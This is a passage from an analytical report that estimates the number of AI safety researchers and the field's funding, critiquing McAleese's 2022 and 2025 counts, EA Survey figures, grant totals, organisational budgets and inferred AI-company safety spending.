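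The real share of the most active tenth was probably higher than 32%. McAleese noted that John Wentworth was an outlier at the far right of the chart, and a cutoff at nine posts excludes anyone like him. But extending the curve without limit is also unrealistic, since it would assign about 135 posts to about three people and raise the top tenth's share to nearly 60%. Half a year of posts is too little data to determine the behaviour of the few people at the top.

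In an earlier version of the post, McAleese used Price's law, under which half of the work comes from a group whose size is the square root of the total number of authors. For 111 authors, that would be 10 or 11 people. He switched to Lotka's law when a reader told him it was more accurate.

He concluded from the curve that twice as many researchers would write twice as many posts. This follows from the formula because every term is multiplied by C. It assumes that newcomers post as often as existing members, which cannot be tested with six months of data.

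He wrote that extra posts would not necessarily speed up progress, and that extra researchers would help more if large problems could be split into parts. Each post counts as one, whether it is a proof, a summary of someone else's paper or a question. Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of measuring research by papers or citations "massive".

By 2020, for example, MIRI kept most of its research private by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 items in Riedel and Deibel's database were papers first released as preprints several years earlier. One of them, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, had been available since at least 2017. The papers therefore can't show how much work MIRI's staff did in 2020. Correcting the dates would remove the older work from that year's count but still leave out the private research.

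### The EA Survey and the figure of 430

Surveys can reach people who publish nothing. In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, Benjamin Todd estimated how many committed effective altruists worked on each problem in 2019. He took the share of highly engaged respondents to that year's EA Survey who were working on AI, 18%, and applied it to about 2,357 people. The result in his table is 430. (Exactly 18% would be 424, so he presumably used an unrounded percentage.)

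Todd's figure is sometimes close to estimates of the number of alignment researchers, but the survey question behind it was about which problem areas people were working on. Someone who managed an office, organised events or studied part-time could answer "AI" as truthfully as a full-time researcher. Alignment researchers who weren't effective altruists would not appear. Leech put EA safety at about 110 researchers in 2020, roughly a quarter of Todd's figure.

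The 18% is AI's share of the answers, not the share of people who chose AI. Respondents could choose several areas, so Todd scaled the answers to add up to 100%. If people chose two areas each on average, 36% of them, or about 850 people, would have chosen AI. The scaling is a sensible way to divide up a movement's effort, but it assumes that someone who chose two areas split their time evenly between them.

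Todd also mistakenly believed that the 2,357 covered the same group as his 18%, which came from respondents who rated their engagement with effective altruism 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. In October 2021 he added a correction saying that about 2,300 was the number who would answer 4 or 5. The article he had taken the total from, also published by 80,000 Hours, estimates 2,315 people at those two levels and 6,500 at levels 3 to 5.

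The figure of 430 is therefore too high for people at level 5 alone. It may still be about right for levels 4 and 5 together, since Todd checked the answers of people at level 4 and found them so similar to those at level 5 that he didn't redo his tables. McAleese later gave a figure of 450 people working on AI safety among about 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists in 2021. If that figure came from the same kind of survey answer, the label had been changed from "working on AI" to "working on AI safety".

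### Survey invitation lists

The number of invitations sent out for two surveys of people who worked on AI risk gives another kind of estimate of the field's size, because sending out a survey requires deciding who belongs to the field and finding their addresses.

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett surveyed researchers to learn which kinds of catastrophe they found most likely. In August 2020 they invited 135 people and received 75 replies. The invitees were prominent safety and governance researchers at leading organisations, including CHAI, MIRI, FHI, CSET and Open Philanthropy, and some independent researchers.

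In 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term AI risk about how likely an existential catastrophe was if people did too little technical safety research, or if AI systems did not do what their users intended. He invited about 117 people, and 44 replied. His post *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* (2021) groups respondents under OpenAI, FHI, DeepMind, CHAI or UC Berkeley, MIRI, Open Philanthropy, and no stated affiliation. The last group includes both independent researchers and people who chose not to name their employer, so the replies can't be used to count independents.

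The two surveys together reached between 135 people, if everyone on Bensinger's list was also on the other, and 252, if nobody was on both. That range is a minimum for the field in 2020 and 2021, including governance, because both lists left out people the organisers didn't know or didn't consider prominent enough. The range is consistent with Hogarth and Benaich's figure of fewer than 100 alignment researchers at seven organisations in 2021.

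Someone with both lists of names could estimate the size of the field the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the second list were a random sample of the field, the first list would include the same share of the second list as of the whole field. The size of the field would then be 117 × 135 divided by the number of people on both lists. An overlap of 60 people would suggest a field of about 263, and an overlap of 40 about 395.

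Neither list was a random sample. Both drew on CHAI, FHI, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. But Clarke and his co-authors did not name OpenAI or DeepMind among the organisations they had contacted. If they left out both companies, the overlap would be smaller and the estimate higher.

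## Growth curves drawn from the 2022 count, checked against a 2025 recount

McAleese also used his 2022 list to estimate how fast the field was growing. He took each organisation's founding year and its size in 2022, and assumed it had grown in a straight line from zero. CHAI, for example, started in 2016 and had 30 people in the table he used, so his model has it gaining five people a year and reaching 15 in 2019.

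He added up the organisations for each year since 2000 and fitted an exponential curve to the totals. The best fit was growth of 28% a year in the number of technical researchers and 14% a year in the number of organisations.

He then extended the curves. His graph shows 1,000 technical researchers by 2028, but he gave 2030 in his conclusions. Going from 300 people in 2022 to 1,000 in 2030 would require only 16% annual growth. His dates for organisations are also later than his growth rate implies. At 14% a year, 20 organisations would become 40 in a little over five years, or by 2027, but he gave 2029 in one place and 2030 in another.

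### Problems with the 2022 curve

The straight lines don't show how an organisation's size fluctuated between its founding and 2022. OpenAI's safety staff may well have shrunk in 2021 if some of the people who left for Anthropic that year had worked on safety, but in the model it grows from 13 to 17. McAleese also treated the Alignment Forum as an organisation of 50 people that started from zero in 2018, so the model includes no independent researchers before the website opened.

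The 2022 count omits organisations that had already closed, so the model's early totals are too low and its growth rate is too high. The model's total, excluding organisations founded in 2022, rises from about 40 people in 2017 to 197 in 2022, or 38% a year. If groups that later closed had employed another 20 people in 2017, the rate would fall to 27%.

McAleese also didn't update the table behind the curve when he corrected his main count, so its total is 237, compared with 277 in the final count. The table still has ten people too many at CHAI and MIRI combined, has 50 forum authors instead of the 80 people in "Other", and leaves out four groups with 20 people between them.

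He put the curve's value for 2022 at about 200, but it was probably nearer 230, because he later gave the model's prediction for 2025 as 484, and 484/1.28³ is 231. A curve starting at 231 also reaches about 1,000 in 2028, while one starting at 200 reaches only 880. Most of the gap between 231 and 277 therefore comes from the old table.

### The recount of September 2025

McAleese published a new count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, on 27 September 2025. He listed 70 technical organisations with 629 full-time equivalents. Three of the organisations had closed, and excluding them left 604 full-time equivalents, which he rounded to 600. He also counted about 500 non-technical workers at 49 organisations, for a total of 1,100.

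He searched for organisations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites. He also looked at LinkedIn and at what each organisation had published, but called the final figures intuitive guesses. At non-technical organisations, he often had to guess what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety. One reader noticed he had listed Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The corrected table lists it once, with 30.

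The new fitted curves grow by 24% a year for technical organisations and 21% for their staff. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and McAleese described it as growth of about 30% a year. But a straight line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth keeps falling.

McAleese also changed how he estimated past years. In the 2025 model, he assigned each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding, so Anthropic has 40 safety staff in 2021 and DeepMind has 30 in 2010. One reader questioned the model's figure of about 50 people for 2015, remembering at most 30 doing this kind of research then. McAleese agreed that the figure was too high and suggested it would be more realistic to assume that organisations started small and grew steadily.

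The next table shows how much the choice matters. The last column applies the straight-line rule from 2022 to the organisations on the 2025 list.

| Year | 2022 list, straight-line growth | 2025 list, constant size | 2025 list, straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 25 | 108 | 26 |
| 2021 | 137 | 264 | 87 |
| 2022 | 197–237 | 386 | 132 |

The recount implies 264 technical workers in 2021 and 386 in 2022 if organisations never changed size, but only 87 and 132 if they all grew steadily from zero. Most organisations probably fell between these two cases, so the recount is compatible with the 2022 figure of 277 but can't confirm it. The first column gives a range because a group founded in 2022 could count as either zero or its full size that year.

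Another reader noticed that McAleese had raised his estimates for earlier years and suggested that he kept finding groups that had already existed for some time. On that view, the 2025 count was probably also too low, by a factor of 1.5 to 2. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations but had also dropped the straight-line rule. The 2016 row supports the rule change as the explanation, since the two lists give almost the same number for that year when the same rule is applied to both. The upward revision for 2016 is therefore weak evidence that the 2025 count was too low, though that count may still be incomplete.

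### How well the forecast did

A number that grows 28% a year increases by a factor of 1.28³, or about 2.1, in three years. The result for 2025 depends on the 2022 figure used.

| Starting figure for 2022 | Source | Forecast for 2025 | Recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277 | Direct count | 581 | 604 |
| 231 | Curve, worked back from 484 | 484 | 604 |
| 200 | Curve, as McAleese rounded it | 419 | 604 |

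McAleese used the curve's value of 484 and reported an error of about 20%. If he had started from the direct count, the error would have been 4%. His rounded totals of 300 and 600 imply growth of 26% a year.

This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person made both counts in much the same way. If he missed half of the field both times, the growth rate would still be correct even though both totals were wrong. The 2022 range was also so wide that almost any result would fit. At 28% annual growth, 99 to 558 people in 2022 would become about 210 to 1,170 in 2025.

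The two counts also differ in scope. The 2025 table has no equivalent of the 80 people in the 2022 count's "Other" category. McAleese told a reader that the new list covered risks from misuse as well as from AI systems with the wrong goals. It includes several AI security companies, for example. Matching the named groups in the two counts shows where the increase came from.

| | Technical | Non-technical |
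|---|---|---|
| Named groups in the 2022 count | 197 | 76 |
| The same groups in 2025, if still active | 223 | 166 |
| Groups founded by 2022 with no row of their own in that year's table | 143 | 128 |
| Groups founded later | 238 | 195 |
| **Total in 2025** | **604** | **489** |

The technical groups from the 2022 table grew by only 13% in three years. Growth at Anthropic, Apart Research and a few others barely outweighed the closures and the lower figures for CHAI and OpenAI. New organisations account for much more of the increase, with 50 people at the UK government's AI Security Institute and 31 at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do.

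The growth rate of technical organisations depends on how many of the 143 people at older groups worked on safety in 2022. If none did, the named organisations grew from 197 people to 604, or 45% a year; if all did, they grew from 340, or 21% a year. McAleese's 28% is within this range, but the range is wide enough to give very different forecasts for 2030.

The non-technical figures are even less suitable for measuring growth. An increase from 100 to 500 people in three years would be growth of 71% a year, but the 2025 list includes older institutes that McAleese had left out in 2022, such as AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work on many social effects of AI. If the 128 people at such groups were all already there in 2022, the rate would fall to about 34%. He also raised his figure for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from four to 25. Someone who worked there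 thought that perhaps a quarter of those 25, or about six people, did relevant work. They expected Ada's figure to be too high for the same reason. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated.

The forecast of 1,000 technical researchers by 2028 still looked reasonable after the recount. Reaching it from 604 people would take growth of 18% a year, less than the 21% McAleese had just fitted. One reader thought the latest points looked more like the top of an S-curve, where growth slows and then stops. McAleese answered that 2025 wasn't over, so he had not yet included organisations that would start later in the year. That can't explain the drop in 2024, when new technical groups had 83 people, compared with 136 at those founded in 2023. But the 2025 model leaves out growth at existing organisations, so it would show a slowdown whenever the field expanded by hiring instead of founding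 new groups.

Even steady growth might not make the field less neglected relative to capabilities work. Another reader estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30% to 40% a year. At 35% a year, that research would have grown about 2.5-fold over the three years in which McAleese's rounded technical total doubled.

### What the recount missed

Readers also thought the recount was too low for 2025. One said dozens of organisations doing at least some AI safety work were missing. McAleese said he had never come across the ones this reader named and would work on adding them. The median technical organisation on his list had five people, so 36 missing organisations of that size would add 180 people and raise the technical total to nearly 800.

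A researcher at CHAI pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that openly described their work as AI safety. He also estimated CHAI had 18 technical full-time equivalents, not ten. Another reader thought DeepMind's safety team had at least 40 people, compared with 30 in the table. Correcting the figures for listed organisations would add far fewer people than including a few dozen missing ones, unless the large AI companies had many more safety staff than McAleese thought.

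Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested from a rough estimate of staffing at AI companies that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner carries a few hundred people, while the recount has 90 technical safety staff at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined. Her comparison is weak evidence that McAleese's company figures were low, but it is too imprecise to correct them.

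Nobody appears to have repeated the count in 2026. McAleese had not published a newer version by June, and people studying the field's hiring needs that spring were still asking for a reliable estimate.

### Why 80,000 Hours now says a few thousand

80,000 Hours, the careers charity behind the estimates of 300 and 400, has since given a much larger figure. Its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026) estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the valuable work human minds can do. It cites McAleese's 1,100 as a probable undercount because he included only organisations that explicitly call their work AI safety.

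The description of McAleese's method fits his technical list better than his non-technical one, which includes AI Now and the European AI Office. But the larger figure also covers more kinds of risk. The article's main concerns are AI systems that pursue their own goals, small groups using AI to seize power, easier access to weapons such as engineered pathogens, the welfare of AI systems, and conflict that might end in a war between great powers. Hilton's estimate of 400 excluded people trying to prevent such a war.

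80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also estimates that a few thousand people work on "major AI risks", and adds that not all of them focus on AI systems that seek power. That narrower problem is closer to what most people meant by alignment in 2022. Neither article lists organisations or shows a calculation, so the figure is an informed guess about a group larger than the alignment field.

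The second article mentions the 2022 figure of 300 just before the 1,100 and the few thousand. If these figures were treated as a series, going from 300 to 1,100 in three years would be growth of 54% a year, or 40% starting from Hilton's revised figure of 400. Going from 300 to 3,000 would be growth of 115% a year, but that would compare people working directly on AI safety in 2022 with people working on a much wider set of problems in 2025.

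## Spending: grant records, budgets and inferred company costs

Estimates of the field's spending have the same problems as the headcounts. Funders also publish what they have promised to give, which can differ greatly from what researchers spend in a year.

### Three totals for 2019 and 2020

Benjamin Todd's figure of $40 million for 2019 comes from the same 80,000 Hours article as his estimate of 430 people. He averaged Open Philanthropy's grants to each cause from 2017 to 2019, because the grants were uneven and often covered three years or more. He guessed that other donors gave $30 million a year to effective altruism itself and to causes concerned with the long-term future, and divided this among the causes based on his impressions. He called the results "extremely rough" and had not checked them with the people involved.

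The $40 million is therefore a three-year average of grants plus part of a guess, although people later cited it as spending in 2019. A single grant of $30 million, the amount Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI, would raise such an average by $10 million. Todd also left out donors who did not see themselves as part of effective altruism, so the figure excludes what companies spent on their own safety teams.

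The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* that people would spend between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. The book came out that March, so he couldn't have used full-year accounts.

80,000 Hours put the 2020 figure at about $50 million, the top of Ord's range. Hilton gave the number in his summary without showing a calculation, and it conflicts with a footnote in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. There he estimated that spending on AI capabilities was between $1 billion and $340 billion a year, and added that even $1 billion would be around 100 times the amount spent on reducing the risks. That implies risk-reduction spending of about $10 million rather than $50 million.

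The discrepancy doesn't undermine Hilton's argument. His middle guess for capabilities spending was about £10 billion, more than 200 times $50 million. He reached that guess by assuming that DeepMind's £1 billion of expenses in 2020 was a tenth of the total. But the footnote suggests that he did not work out the $50 million with much care, so it shouldn't be used as a point on a growth curve.

### What the funders recorded in 2021 and 2022

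The forum writer Larks, who reviewed the field every December, added up the grants for 2021, and McAleese added up those for 2022 in a 2023 post. The table gives their figures for AI safety in millions of dollars. The 2021 figure for the Long-Term Future Fund is 66% of the $4.96 million the fund gave out, the share Larks estimated went to AI.

| Funder | 2021 (Larks) | 2022 (McAleese) |
|---|---|---|
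| Open Philanthropy | 68.5 | 73 |
| FTX Future Fund | – | 32 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 13.8 | 7 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3.3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **85.6** | **117** |

McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy can be checked against the foundation's records, which list 47 grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" for 2022, totaling $72.3 million. The three largest make up more than half of that: $14.5 million for alignment projects using deep learning, $13.3 million for research on AI trends at MIT, and $10.7 million for Redwood Research.

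However, the total depends on that label. Open Philanthropy filed about $72 million more of its 2022 grants under growing the part of effective altruism concerned with the long-term future. These included $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum, and more than $4 million for 80,000 Hours. Both helped people get into AI safety. Counting a quarter of this money would raise the 2022 total by about $18 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund gave combined.

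Larks's 2021 total for Open Philanthropy includes one doubtful item, $47 million for CSET, a Georgetown think tank whose work he described as mainly about near-term issues. McAleese counted only ten people there who worked on AI safety. Without CSET, the 2021 total falls from $86 million to $39 million, and the total would have tripled in 2022 instead of rising by 37%.

The figures for the Long-Term Future Fund are slightly inconsistent. McAleese wrote that the fund had given $14.6 million since 2018, about $10 million of it in 2022. But Larks counted almost $5 million in 2021, so those two years alone exceed McAleese's total. Larks had noticed that the fund's website was eight months and about $3.5 million out of date, which may explain the discrepancy. It has little effect on the estimate of the field's total spending because the fund's grants were small.

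### Why grants are not spending

In 2021, Open Philanthropy awarded CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, about $11 million over five years. A table of grants by award date shows the full amount in 2021 and nothing from this grant in the next four years. Spread evenly, the grant would be $2.2 million a year. CHAI spent only $1.25 million in 2021, partly because the pandemic disrupted its plans, so the grant was almost nine times its spending that year.

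Fellowship grants also put several years of funding under a single date. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2020) lists about $2.3 million over five years for ten doctoral students, or $46,000 per student per year, all dated May 2020. It is unclear how much of this money paid for alignment research. Larks checked the publications of the 2018 and 2019 fellows and found that more than half had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021.

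Grants and spending can match over several years but differ within a single year. Open Philanthropy gave the non-profit Ought $1 million over two years in November 2019 and about $1.6 million in 2020. Ought spent $1.2 million in 2020 and $1.4 million in 2021, so the grants and the spending both totalled about $2.6 million. By award date, though, $1 million of the grant money belongs to 2019 and none to 2021.

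Over many years, the differences between grants awarded and money spent should balance out, unless giving is growing. If funders increase their grants by the same amount each year, and recipients spend each grant evenly over three years starting with the year of the award, then spending in any year is the average of that year's grants and those of the previous two, which equals the previous year's grants. By McAleese's figures, the main funds' combined giving rose by about $13 million a year on average, so on these assumptions spending in 2022 would have been about $13 million less than that year's grants. The difference is modest for the field as a whole, but it can be very large for one organisation in one year.

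### Money that passes through several funds

Some funders gave money to other funders. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's income in 2022, so adding up both funders' grants would count that money twice. If the same share applied to the $5 million the fund gave to AI safety, the overlap would be $2 million. McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund from his data.

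He did not mention doing the same for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest grant in 2021 was $2.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, provided the first $2 million or so for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2019, out of donations from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. A dollar could therefore pass from Tallinn to BERI, then to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, then to the Long-Term Future Fund and finally to a researcher, and be counted four times in a total of everyone's donations.

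Smaller donations may also be counted twice. McAleese added $1 million a year for members of Giving What We Can, who pledge a tenth of their income to charity. The organisation recommends the Long-Term Future Fund, so part of the $1 million was probably already in that fund's $5 million. Government funding can overlap with private grants too. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy.

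### What the FTX collapse did to the total

The FTX Future Fund is the least certain entry for 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened the fund that February and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. McAleese gave figures of about $20 million for February to June and about $32 million for February to August. These are compatible if the fund awarded about $12 million more over the summer.

He left out grants after 1 August because recipients often had to return money paid in the three months before the bankruptcy. He also warned that $32 million could be too high if the fund had not paid out many of the earlier awards. The fund's database listed what it had agreed to give, and recipients expecting several instalments may have received only the first.

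Grant totals can also include money that recipients may have to return. According to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*, FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, gave the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million in 2022, and the managers running FTX in bankruptcy later looked into recovering it. Open Philanthropy awarded the centre $5.2 million in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. A grant-based total could therefore include $11.7 million for an organisation where McAleese counted ten technical researchers, but less than half of that was available for research if the centre had to return the FTX money.

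The FTX fund's largest award among McAleese's examples was $5 million to Ought, which had planned to spend about $2 million in 2022. Even if Ought received the full amount, it would probably have spent much of it in later years. Leaving out FTX reduces the 2022 grants from $117 million to $85 million, almost exactly Larks's total for 2021. Nearly all of the apparent growth between the two years therefore came from the FTX fund, which closed before the end of 2022.

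### What the organisations spent

Larks also asked the organisations themselves. The next table gives the budgets and reserves in his December 2021 review, in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise. "Runway" is how many years an organisation could run on its cash and promised grants, which Larks usually calculated by dividing these reserves by the next year's planned budget.

| Organisation | Spent in 2020 | Spent in 2021 | Plan for 2022 | Reserves | Runway in years |
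|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 7.5 | About 7.5 | 6 | 30 | 5.2 |
| CHAI | 1.65 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 11 | 6.2 |
| Ought | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| CSER | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| AI Impacts | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | – | – | – | 3.5 | 2–3 |
| Global Priorities Institute (academic years) | £0.85m | £1m | £1.8m | – | – |
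| Rethink Priorities | 0.88 | 2.1 | 1.5–4, long-term work only | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Convergence | 0.014 | 0.01 | 0.1–0.3 | – | – |
| 80,000 Hours | 3.05 | 3.03 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| BERI | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.9 | About 1 |
| AI Safety Support | 0 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.7 |
| AI Safety Camp | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 1.5 |

Several of these organisations worked mostly on other things. Rethink Priorities spent about $329,000 of its $2.1 million on long-term issues, and AI was only part of that. CSER and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute studied many kinds of catastrophe. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford did philosophy and economics. It told Larks that runway meant little for a university group that must fully fund its staff for several years.

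The 13 organisations that gave 2021 spending in dollars spent about $21 million in total, including their work on other causes. The 12 that gave a figure for reserves held about $66 million, of which MIRI and CHAI held $41 million. Two cryptocurrency donors gave MIRI $19.6 million in 2021, more than twice what it spent that year, and its planned budget for 2022 was smaller. Gifts of that size would make the field look richer in 2021 without paying for any more research that year.

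The research groups' budgets also grew less than the grant totals suggest. MIRI, CHAI, Ought, CSER, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and AI Impacts together spent $11.8 million in 2020 and $12.1 million in 2021, and planned to spend about $12 million in 2022. If total spending rose quickly in those years, the growth must have been elsewhere, probably at new organisations such as Redwood and at the AI companies.

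Larks's review has no budget figures for several organisations. Oxford University had temporarily banned the Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising, and the institute said it therefore could not share its finances. Larks guessed that its budget was relatively large. Neither Redwood, which had ample funding, nor the Alignment Research Center was seeking donations from the public. For CSET, Larks gave only the roughly $50 million it had raised from Open Philanthropy that year. He gave no safety budget for OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, which did not depend on the small donors he was writing for.

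### Inferring what the companies spent

McAleese estimated company spending by working out what the companies' safety teams would cost to run as non-profits. He multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary, then roughly doubled the result to cover other costs. Taxes, insurance and pensions usually add about 30% to an employee's salary, and offices, travel and computing add more. He based the doubling on the tax returns of two non-profits, MIRI and Redwood, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages, respectively.

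| Company | Safety team | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |
| **All four** | | | | **$32 million (19–54)** |

Twenty people at $400,000 each would cost $8 million, but DeepMind's range goes up to $15 million, so he must have allowed for uncertainty about costs as well as team sizes. The overall range of $19–54 million is narrower than the $12–73 million produced by adding the individual ranges. A simulation narrows the range in this way when it treats the four companies' errors as independent, which is doubtful because he applied nearly the same cost rule to every company.

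The multiplier affects the estimate as much as the staff numbers do. Using MIRI's ratio of 1.6 for every company would reduce the $32 million total to about $26 million, while using Redwood's 3.3 would raise it to about $53 million. Anthropic's cost per person also doesn't follow the doubling rule, since doubling $360,000 gives $720,000. Correcting this would add $3 million at the middle of the range for Anthropic's team size.

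McAleese's team sizes look low compared with other counts. His upper limit was 20 people each for DeepMind and OpenAI. In 2022, someone on DeepMind's alignment team had given Larsen and Lifland a range that started at 20, and they put OpenAI's team at 30. The next table applies McAleese's costs per person to each set of staff figures, using the midpoint of any range.

| Staff figures | People at the four companies | Yearly cost |
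|---|---|---|
| Middle of McAleese's 2023 ranges | 60 | $30.5 million |
| McAleese's 2022 technical count | 65 | $32 million |
| The same, with non-technical staff at OpenAI and DeepMind | 85 | $42 million |
| Larsen and Lifland's overview | About 108 | $54 million |

Using the overview's larger team sizes would raise the estimate to the top of McAleese's range, although the overview's figures for Anthropic and Conjecture probably include people who did not work on safety. Counting all of Anthropic as a safety organisation would raise the estimate further. The company had 164 employees according to LinkedIn when McAleese wrote, which on his assumptions would put its cost at $98 million instead of about $15 million.

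None of these versions properly includes the cost of computing. McAleese's multiplier came from non-profits, and he thought the estimate was probably conservative because a company such as OpenAI would spend much more on computing than Redwood did. Computing was expensive even outside the AI companies. In 2022, Open Philanthropy gave Hofvarpnir Studios $1.4 million for a computing cluster for AI safety researchers. A team at a company that trained its own large models could have used far more computing, but the company's accounts would not necessarily show how much of a training run's cost to count as safety spending.

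Fundraising totals don't show how much the companies spent on alignment each year. Conjecture had raised $25 million from investors and Anthropic $1.5 billion. Like grants, this money covers several years of work, and it also pays for building products and more capable models.

### Universities and other donors

McAleese's estimate for universities is the most uncertain. His model of academic funding from outside effective altruism gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year. He chose about $1 million as a conservative best guess, arguing that Open Philanthropy and similar funders already paid for most of the academic groups he knew. CHAI, for example, was already counted in the grant totals.

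Like Leech's estimates of academic work, the range is wide because its lower end includes only academics in effective altruism and its upper end includes the wider research community. The geometric mean of the two ends is about $3.8 million, which is small compared with the $32 million for companies. Only a figure near the upper end would change the overall picture, and it would include spending on academics whom McAleese hadn't counted as safety researchers.

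He estimated that individual donors gave at least $1 million a year. That is a cautious figure for an ordinary year, but the gifts to MIRI show that a single donor could give many times more.

### Comparing the money with the people

Adding these sources to the four funds gives a total for 2022:

| Source | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Four main funds | 117 |
| Four AI companies | 32 |
| Universities | 1 |
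| Giving What We Can members | 1 |
| Other individual donors | At least 1 |
| **Total** | **About 152** |

McAleese counted 363 people in 2022 before rounding, so spending of about $150 million works out to roughly $410,000 per person. Some company researchers certainly cost that much. But excluding the four companies still leaves about $120 million for some 278 people, or $430,000 each, even though many of them were students, trainees and independent researchers.

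Budgets suggest a much lower figure. MIRI, CHAI and Ought planned to spend $9.75 million in 2022. They had about 45 people, based on McAleese's counts for MIRI and CHAI and Larsen and Lifland's for Ought, so the average was about $217,000 per person. It ranged from $70,000 at CHAI to $600,000 at MIRI. CHAI's figure is low partly because most of the people on its website were students or interns, and other bodies such as BERI paid for some of its work. MIRI's is high partly because McAleese counted only its researchers. Three organisations are a small sample, but if $217,000 were typical of the 278 people outside the companies, total spending on them would have been about $60 million, half of what donors appeared to give.

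Unspent money explains part of the gap. Leaving out all of FTX's grants, which is probably too much, removes $32 million, and allowing for the delay in spending multi-year grants removes perhaps another $13 million. That would leave about $107 million, or $295,000 per person. Some awards still look too large for one year. Redwood's $10.7 million grant comes to about $890,000 for each of the 12 researchers McAleese counted there. Either the grant was meant to last longer than a year or Redwood had large costs besides salaries, as its tax return suggests.

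The grants also paid for people whom McAleese left out or counted only in part. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $5 million for the SERI MATS training programme through four grants to three organisations. McAleese wrote that the programme cost less than $1 million, which may have been true of a single round. About $8 million more went to policy institutes, including the Center for a New American Security and the Wilson Center. Their staff worked on many subjects besides AI, and few would have appeared on a list of AI safety researchers.

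Support staff may account for even more. McAleese left them out, but donors had to pay them. If 770 people worked in supporting roles, as Hilton estimated, spending would average about $130,000 per worker. His estimate was extremely uncertain, but even 200 support staff would reduce the average from $410,000 to about $270,000.

The headcount could also be too low. At the top of McAleese's range, 761 people, $150 million would come to $197,000 per person, close to the average at MIRI, CHAI and Ought. The money alone can't show whether he missed that many researchers, because unspent grants and uncounted support staff would produce the same high average.

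The average depends heavily on who is counted. Todd's 2019 figures of $40 million and 430 people give $93,000 per person, less than a quarter of the 2022 figure. This gap reflects differences in what was counted, not a quadrupling of pay in three years. Todd's 430 was AI's share of the work reported by highly engaged effective altruists, including work other than research, and his $40 million excluded spending by the companies that paid some of them. Dividing the same $40 million by Leech's estimate of about 110 researchers in 2020 gives $364,000 per person.

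## How concentrated the field was in a few laboratories and funders

In 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together employed between a fifth and just over a third of technical alignment researchers. The foundation Open Philanthropy gave nearly two-thirds of the money from the four main funds. These shares are based on rough figures that different people collected at different dates, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

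### The three companies' share of researchers

McAleese counted 20 technical researchers at OpenAI, 20 at DeepMind and 15 at Anthropic, together 55 of his 277, or 20%. Excluding the 80 mostly unaffiliated people in his "Other" row raises the share to 55 of 197, or 28%. If non-technical staff are added to the full count, the three companies have 75 of 363 people, or 21%.

The share is much higher, at 36–37%, in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*. Larsen and Lifland listed 85 to 90 people at the three companies out of 227 to 248 in all, but they counted all of Anthropic's technical staff and left out most independent researchers. The next table adjusts their figures one step at a time to match McAleese's choices.

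| Step | Three companies | All technical staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Lifland's figures | 85–90 | 227–248 | 36–37% |
| Count 15 people at Anthropic, not 35 | 65–70 | 207–228 | 31% |
| Add the 80 people in "Other" | 65–70 | 287–308 | 23% |
| Count 20 people at OpenAI, not 30 | 55–60 | 277–298 | 20% |

Independent researchers account for about eight percentage points of the gap, Anthropic for about six and OpenAI for three. About a dozen people probably appear twice in the last two rows, because Larsen and Lifland included a few independents. Removing the duplicates would raise the final share to 21%.

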